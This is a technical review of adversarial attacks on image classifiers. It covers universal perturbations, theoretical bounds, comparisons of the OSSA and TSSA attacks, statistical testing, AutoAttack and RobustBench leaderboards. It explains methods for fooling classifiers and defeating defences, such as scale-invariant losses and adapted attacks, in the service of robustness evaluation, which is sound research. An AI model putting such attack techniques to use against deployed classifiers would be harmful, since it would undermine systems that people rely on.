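One δ can fool many images only if the decision boundary is similar in some way around them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest successful perturbation, which is perpendicular to the boundary, for many validation images. Most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. A random vector with an L2 norm of 2,000 from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled 38% of new images. If the perturbations' directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one, roughly 20,000.

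Flat boundaries could account for that 38%. By the √d rule, a random length of 20,000 implies a typical boundary distance of about 50. A random vector of length 2,000 in the 100-dimensional subspace has a component along any given direction in that subspace with a standard deviation of 200. This component exceeds 50, with the right sign, about 40% of the time.

The 85% for the full algorithm is harder to explain this way. If the boundaries are flat, δ can push an image across its nearest boundary only if it points towards that boundary, in which case −δ points away from it. If the directions from the images to their nearest boundaries were evenly split between opposite directions, no δ could fool more than half of the images by crossing those boundaries. This limit would not apply if the directions tended towards one side, but then the sum of the individual perturbations should also point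 to that side and work well. The sum fooled far fewer images than a universal perturbation of similar length.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) proposes curvature as the cause, in contrast to earlier explanations based on flat boundaries. Suppose an image is at a distance ρ from the boundary, and in some direction parallel to the nearest piece of boundary, the boundary bends around the image like a circle of radius R. Moving sideways then reaches it after a distance of

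√(2Rρ − ρ²).

With ρ = 50, a sideways step of 2,000 is enough if R is at most about 40,000. That is 800 times ρ, so the bend can be gentle. The step works in both directions, so opposite signs are no longer a problem. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) explains that universal perturbations follow directly if many images share such directions, and that stronger curvature allows shorter perturbations.

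The later version of the analysis, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), presents both mechanisms. Flat boundaries are enough to produce universal perturbations when the directions perpendicular to them are correlated, as in a linear classifier. Deep networks also have a shared subspace in which the boundary curves towards most images. The paper reports measurements that support this assumption and recommends suppressing the shared directions during training. Retraining on perturbed images helps less. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried it on VGG-F, a newly computed perturbation still fooled 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and a second round of retraining did not improve this further.

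### Bounds from gradients and margins

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the curvature in this account is defined at the nearest boundary point to each input, which makes it hard to check in practice. Their own bounds use quantities that an experimenter can compute at the input. For a two-class network with score f, the margin m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ estimates the distance to the boundary from an input with a positive score. Suppose the attacker may move only within a subspace V, and V contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but a share q of these inputs. If the network is linear, the fooling rate satisfies

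F(V, ε) ≥ Pr [ m(x) ≤ αε ] − q.

If the gradient can change as the input moves, the theorems replace α with a smaller value and may also limit the budget. Such changes therefore weaken this guarantee, whereas in the curvature account they make universal perturbations possible. The two results are compatible because each gives a sufficient condition for an attack to succeed.

The bound applies to random inputs as well as data. For standard Gaussian inputs with 784 entries and a flat boundary through the origin, a random 28-dimensional subspace contains about 19% of the gradient's length. A budget of 5.3 within that subspace therefore fools about 68% of inputs, the same share as a budget of 1 with no restriction on direction. On a dataset, the fooling rate depends on how many margins are small and how closely the gradients align.

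Dohmatob and colleagues also show how to find a good V by taking the directions along which the gradients at many inputs are most concentrated. If a single direction accounts for 90% of the gradients' total squared length, the gradient's component along it is at least half the gradient's length for at least 87% of inputs. If the direction accounts for only 30%, this is guaranteed for only 7% of inputs.

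An input counts as fooled in F(V, ε) if at least one perturbation in V within the budget ε changes its class. Even when V is one-dimensional, the attacker can choose a different length and sign for each input, so F(V, ε) is at least as high as the fooling rate of any fixed δ in V within the same budget.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and on a trained LeNet that separates the digits 0 and 8, and report that the bounds are close to the measured fooling rates. But they drew the bounds by assuming that the gradient does not change as the input moves. The agreement is therefore good evidence that these networks are nearly linear over the distances tested, but it does not verify the part of the theorems that allows the gradient to change. The theory covers only classification into two classes, and it applies to trained networks only if their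 weights stayed close to their initial values or only their last layer was trained.

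## Comparing gains in fooling rate across datasets

With an L2 budget of 1.0, OSSA fools 30.9% of MNIST digits on the ReLU network that Tron and colleagues trained, and 91.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs on another of their networks. TSSA's gain over OSSA is 4.0 percentage points on the digits and 4.2 on the photographs. These gains are almost equal, but OSSA leaves 69.1% of the digits and only 8.8% of the photographs for the second step to fool. Whether the second step helps more on one dataset depends on which budgets one compares and how one measures the improvement.

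### Matching the budgets

Scaling the budgets to the length of the inputs makes this comparison worse. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph has about 3.2 times the L2 length of an average digit, so the photographs would get a budget of about 3.2. OSSA already fools 95.8% of them at a budget of 1.8.

Image preparation also changes what a budget means. Garaev and colleagues used different budgets for a network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32. Enlarging an image and its perturbation that much multiplies their L2 norms by seven and leaves their L∞ norms unchanged. Many experimenters also normalise pixel values by dividing them by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. This makes every distance about four times as large, so a budget of 1.0 would equal about 0.25 on the original pixel scale. Tron and colleagues state that they did not normalise the MNIST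 inputs, but they don't mention normalisation in their table for CIFAR-10, so their budgets for the two datasets may be in different units.

Gains are safer to compare at budgets where OSSA, the weaker attack, does about equally well. OSSA's fooling rate is 61.4% on the MNIST digits at a budget of 1.5 and 67.3% on the photographs at 0.4. TSSA raises the rate by 5.2 points on the digits and 4.5 on the photographs, so by this comparison the second step helps slightly more on MNIST.

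That order does not hold along the whole curve. The next table lists the gain at exactly equal OSSA rates, calculated by straight-line interpolation between the published rates, along with some other measures.

| TSSA's advantage over OSSA | MNIST, ReLU | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain where OSSA fools 50% | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Gain where OSSA fools 65% | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Gain where OSSA fools 80% | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |
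| Gain where OSSA fools 90% | 3.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Largest published gain | 5.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Reduction in the budget that fools half the inputs | 6% | 7% |
| Reduction in the average budget needed | 7% | 15% |

TSSA's gain over OSSA is larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 where OSSA fools half to two thirds of the inputs, but larger on CIFAR-10 where OSSA fools 80% or more. The first CIFAR-10 figure is the least certain because it is based on rates at only two budgets, 0.2 and 0.4, and the gain nearly triples between them.

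### Measures of gain

TSSA's gain over OSSA is 5.2 points on MNIST at a budget of 1.5 and 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 1.0. Dividing these gains by the fraction of inputs that OSSA misses gives 13% and 48%, which reverses the order of the datasets. The order can reverse only because OSSA's rate differs between the datasets; if it were the same, both gains would be divided by the same number. The ratio is also unstable when OSSA misses few inputs. At a budget of 4.5 on MNIST, OSSA misses about 20 digits out of 10,000 and TSSA misses almost none, so the ratio is close to 100% although the gain is only 0.2 points.

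The largest gain on each curve is nearly the same for both datasets, but it occurs at a budget of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and it does not show how the shapes of the two curves differ. It also tends to be too high, because each measured gain contains some random error, and the largest of many is likely to be one whose error is positive.

The order of the datasets can reverse again if we compare the saving in budget instead of the gain in fooling rate. The gain is larger on MNIST at a budget of 1.5 than on CIFAR-10 at 0.4, but to match TSSA, OSSA would need about 8% more budget on MNIST and about 17% more on CIFAR-10. This is because OSSA's fooling rate rises less with extra budget on CIFAR-10. Raising the budget by half there, from 0.4 to 0.6, adds 13.6 points, while raising it by a third on MNIST, from 1.5 to 2.0, adds 20.6 points.

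The budget at which an attack fools half the inputs is an upper bound on their median boundary distance. On MNIST, this budget falls from about 1.31 for OSSA to 1.24 for TSSA, and on CIFAR-10 from about 0.26 to 0.24. An advantage of this measure is that the few inputs that are hardest to fool don't affect it, but it also doesn't reflect how an attack performs at larger budgets.

The area between two fooling-rate curves compares the attacks across all budgets. If an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, this area equals the average reduction in the budget needed to succeed. The reduction is about 0.10 on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, or 7% and 15% of the average budget OSSA needs. These averages are approximate because OSSA can overshoot at large budgets and because the CIFAR-10 curve stops at 1.8, where OSSA still fails to fool the classifier on 4.2% of the photographs.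 If a paper publishes the whole curve, readers can calculate any of these measures and rely less on the one its authors prefer.

### Sampling error with paired results

In the XOR experiment, Tron and colleagues reported a gain of half a point on 5,000 random inputs. If that means half a percentage point, TSSA succeeded on 25 more inputs than OSSA, a difference that chance might produce. If both fooling rates are near 50% and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 5,000), or 1 percentage point, twice the gain.

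The results are not independent, though, because both attacks start from the same points. A point close to the decision boundary is easy for both, and such points cancel out of the comparison. Let b be the number of inputs that only TSSA fools, c the number that only OSSA fools, and n the total. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the disagreements. If the attacks are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either, and (b − c)/√(b + c) roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 are unlikely. The next table gives four ways TSSA could fool 25 more points out of 5,000.

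| Only TSSA succeeds | Only OSSA succeeds | Standard error | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.10 points | 5.0 |
| 93 | 68 | 0.25 points | 2.0 |
| 525 | 500 | 0.64 points | 0.8 |
| 1,263 | 1,238 | 1.00 points | 0.5 |

The same half-point gain is strong evidence in the first row and almost none in the last. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the attacks have different outcomes on no more than about 160 of the 5,000 points. Tron and colleagues don't report how many points differ, so readers can't judge a gain this small.

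Larger gains are more certain. For the gain of 5.2 points on MNIST, the published rates imply that the two attacks disagree on at most 72% of the digits. Even at 72%, the standard error would be 0.85 points, about a sixth of the gain. The gain of 0.5 points at a budget of 0.5 is as uncertain as the one on XOR. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the tables give rates to the nearest 0.1 point, so the difference between two rates can be off by up to 0.1 point.

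### Variation between training runs

These standard errors account for the sampling of test inputs but not for differences between networks. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), three CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed averaged 46.95% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. With that spread and three runs of each method, the difference between two training methods has a standard error of 0.44 points, so an improvement of half a point would be weak evidence that one method is better. For the same training method on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was only 0.08 points.

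An average can also hide runs that fail altogether. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.46 points over the strongest published method of fast adversarial training, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. The paper uses published scores for the other methods instead of retraining them. Without an added safeguard, its method collapsed in half of the runs, a far larger effect than the 0.46-point gain.

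When two attacks target the same network, some of the variation between networks cancels, just as some of the variation between inputs does. An experimenter should therefore calculate the gain for each network separately and report how much the gains vary. Tron and colleagues report no repeated runs, but at a budget of 1.0 their gain was about three times as large on one MNIST network as on the other, so the choice of network may matter more than sampling error.

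### AutoAttack and the cost of a strong attack

A gain is also only as informative as the attack it is measured against. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each network. It runs four attacks in turn:

1. Auto-PGD takes 100 gradient steps to raise the usual training loss. Its first steps are twice as long as the budget, and it projects the result back within the budget each time. It halves the step length when progress slows, and then restarts from the best point so far.
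2. A targeted version of Auto-PGD takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a different loss.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack tries random changes to the image, with up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

The second attack needs its own loss because the usual one can fail on a very confident network. If a designer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but its top probability comes so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. The replacement loss is a ratio. In its untargeted form, it is

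−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. One defended CIFAR-10 network still classified 89.48% of images correctly under the first attack and none under the second.

AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of its four parts does. When Croce and Hein applied it to 49 defended networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8 of those. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which came from a 200-step attack with 180 restarts.

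Weak attacks overstate robustness, because failing to find an adversarial example counts as a successful defence. The size of this error varies enough between networks to change their ranking. Under AutoAttack's first component alone, one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 44.75% and another had 64.42%. Under the full ensemble, these fell to 44.04% and 36.64%.

AutoAttack is thorough, so it can take much more computation than a two-step attack. On ten classes, TSSA needs 20 gradients per image and OSSA needs 10. AutoAttack may take 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on an image where every part of the attack fails, but it stops early once one part succeeds. Tron and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give their method 100 steps as well.

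Comparing attacks with equal numbers of steps is a fair way to test whether one direction is better than another. To compare efficiency, the attacks should have equal computation. TSSA uses 20 gradients, enough for an ordinary gradient attack with 20 steps, but Tron and colleagues did not test TSSA against such an attack. Croce and Hein caution that the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength, since ordinary projected gradient descent usually stops improving after a few iterations. Plotting the fooling rate against the number of gradients would show what each attack achieves with any given amount of computation.

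### RobustBench and its current leaders

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks defended networks using AutoAttack. Each track has one budget: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. A network must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and produce that output without solving an optimisation problem. Networks that break these rules often make gradients harder to use without becoming much more robust.

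AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because a search without gradients should not do better than one with them. On one network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.50%. Running it with 30 restarts instead of one then reduced robust accuracy to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore also records the lowest robust accuracy that any outside attack has achieved.

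As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second-place network was the same network plus MeanSparse, a component that suppresses small variations in internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track, an adapted attack also lowered a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, which moved it from first place to second.

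*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another MeanSparse network as the most robust on ImageNet, at 62.12%. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack might lower it by a few points too. *VanillaBench* also gives 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result, without the later correction.

Robust accuracies from different datasets are as hard to compare as gains. The ImageNet leader's robust accuracy is 11.6 points below the CIFAR-10 leader's, but the ImageNet network also classifies fewer unmodified images correctly (78.80%, compared with 93.68%). The attacks overturn 21% of each network's correct predictions. This doesn't show that the two networks are equally robust, because the attack budgets also differ.

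Bunzel's main criticism is that such rankings hide how much the defences reduce ordinary accuracy. Across 186 networks, the average loss relative to undefended networks of the same or a similar design ranged from 3.5 points on the L2 track for CIFAR-10 to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. He also notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024 and that the datasets have not changed for years. Using a single budget per track is another weakness, because Scionis and colleagues found that rankings change with ε. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms, averaged over ten networks, but that number needs checking because the paper's list of RobustBench's ten leading networks doesn't match RobustBench's own ranking.

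Small changes in the test procedure can shift results by as much as the gains that researchers claim. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out FAB, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. Comparisons within the paper avoid most of this problem because every network is tested on the same images with the same attacks. Margins at the top of a leaderboard can be even smaller. Croce and colleagues mention two attacks on a well-known CIFAR-10 network that differed by 0.03 points, or three test images, and recommend comparing attacks on many networks.

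Neither AutoAttack's published evaluations nor RobustBench covers random inputs. Both measure robust accuracy, which requires each input to have a correct label, and RobustBench chooses budgets small enough that an image's true label should not change. Croce and colleagues also gave the networks unfamiliar images, such as house numbers and textures, but they only checked whether the networks were less confident about these images and did not attack them.

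### Designing a fair comparison of random inputs and data points

Existing experiments on noise and images often differ in more than the inputs. Salvatore and colleagues, for instance, required 90% confidence in a chosen class when they started from noise, but accepted any wrong class when they ran AutoAttack on photographs. Nobody can subtract one of these results from the other. A fair comparison of OSSA and TSSA would keep everything except the inputs the same:

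1. Train several copies of one network from different random seeds, and use all of them for every kind of input.
2. Take 10,000 test images and generate 10,000 random inputs from a stated distribution.
3. Run both attacks on every input over the same range of budgets in the same norm, with the same limits on pixel values.
4. Use the network's own prediction as the starting label for images as well as noise, and count changed predictions.
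5. Record the result for each input, so that the number of disagreements between the attacks is available.

The experimenter should state the noise distribution, because different kinds of noise differ in length and can give different fooling rates. The experimenter should also report how the network divides the noise among its classes, since the minimum fooling rate depends on that division.

Pixel limits restrict an attack on a mostly black digit more than one on uniform noise, where few pixels are close to either limit. Shuffling the pixels of each test image in a new random order would give a third set of inputs that helps to separate this effect from the others. Shuffled images have the same pixel values and lengths as the originals but no recognisable structure. If they behave like the original images, the pixel values probably explain much of any difference from uniform noise.

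Fooling rates at equal budgets show whether the model is easier to fool on noise or on images. To find out where the second step helps more, the experimenter should also compare gains at budgets where OSSA has the same fooling rate on both.

The two sets contain different inputs, so their errors do not cancel, and the standard error of the difference between the two gains is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Suppose the attacks disagree on 10% of inputs in each set of 10,000. Each gain then has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the experiment could barely detect a difference of 1 point on a single network. More noise inputs are easy to generate, but adding them alone cannot bring the standard error of the difference below the 0.3 points that come from the test images.
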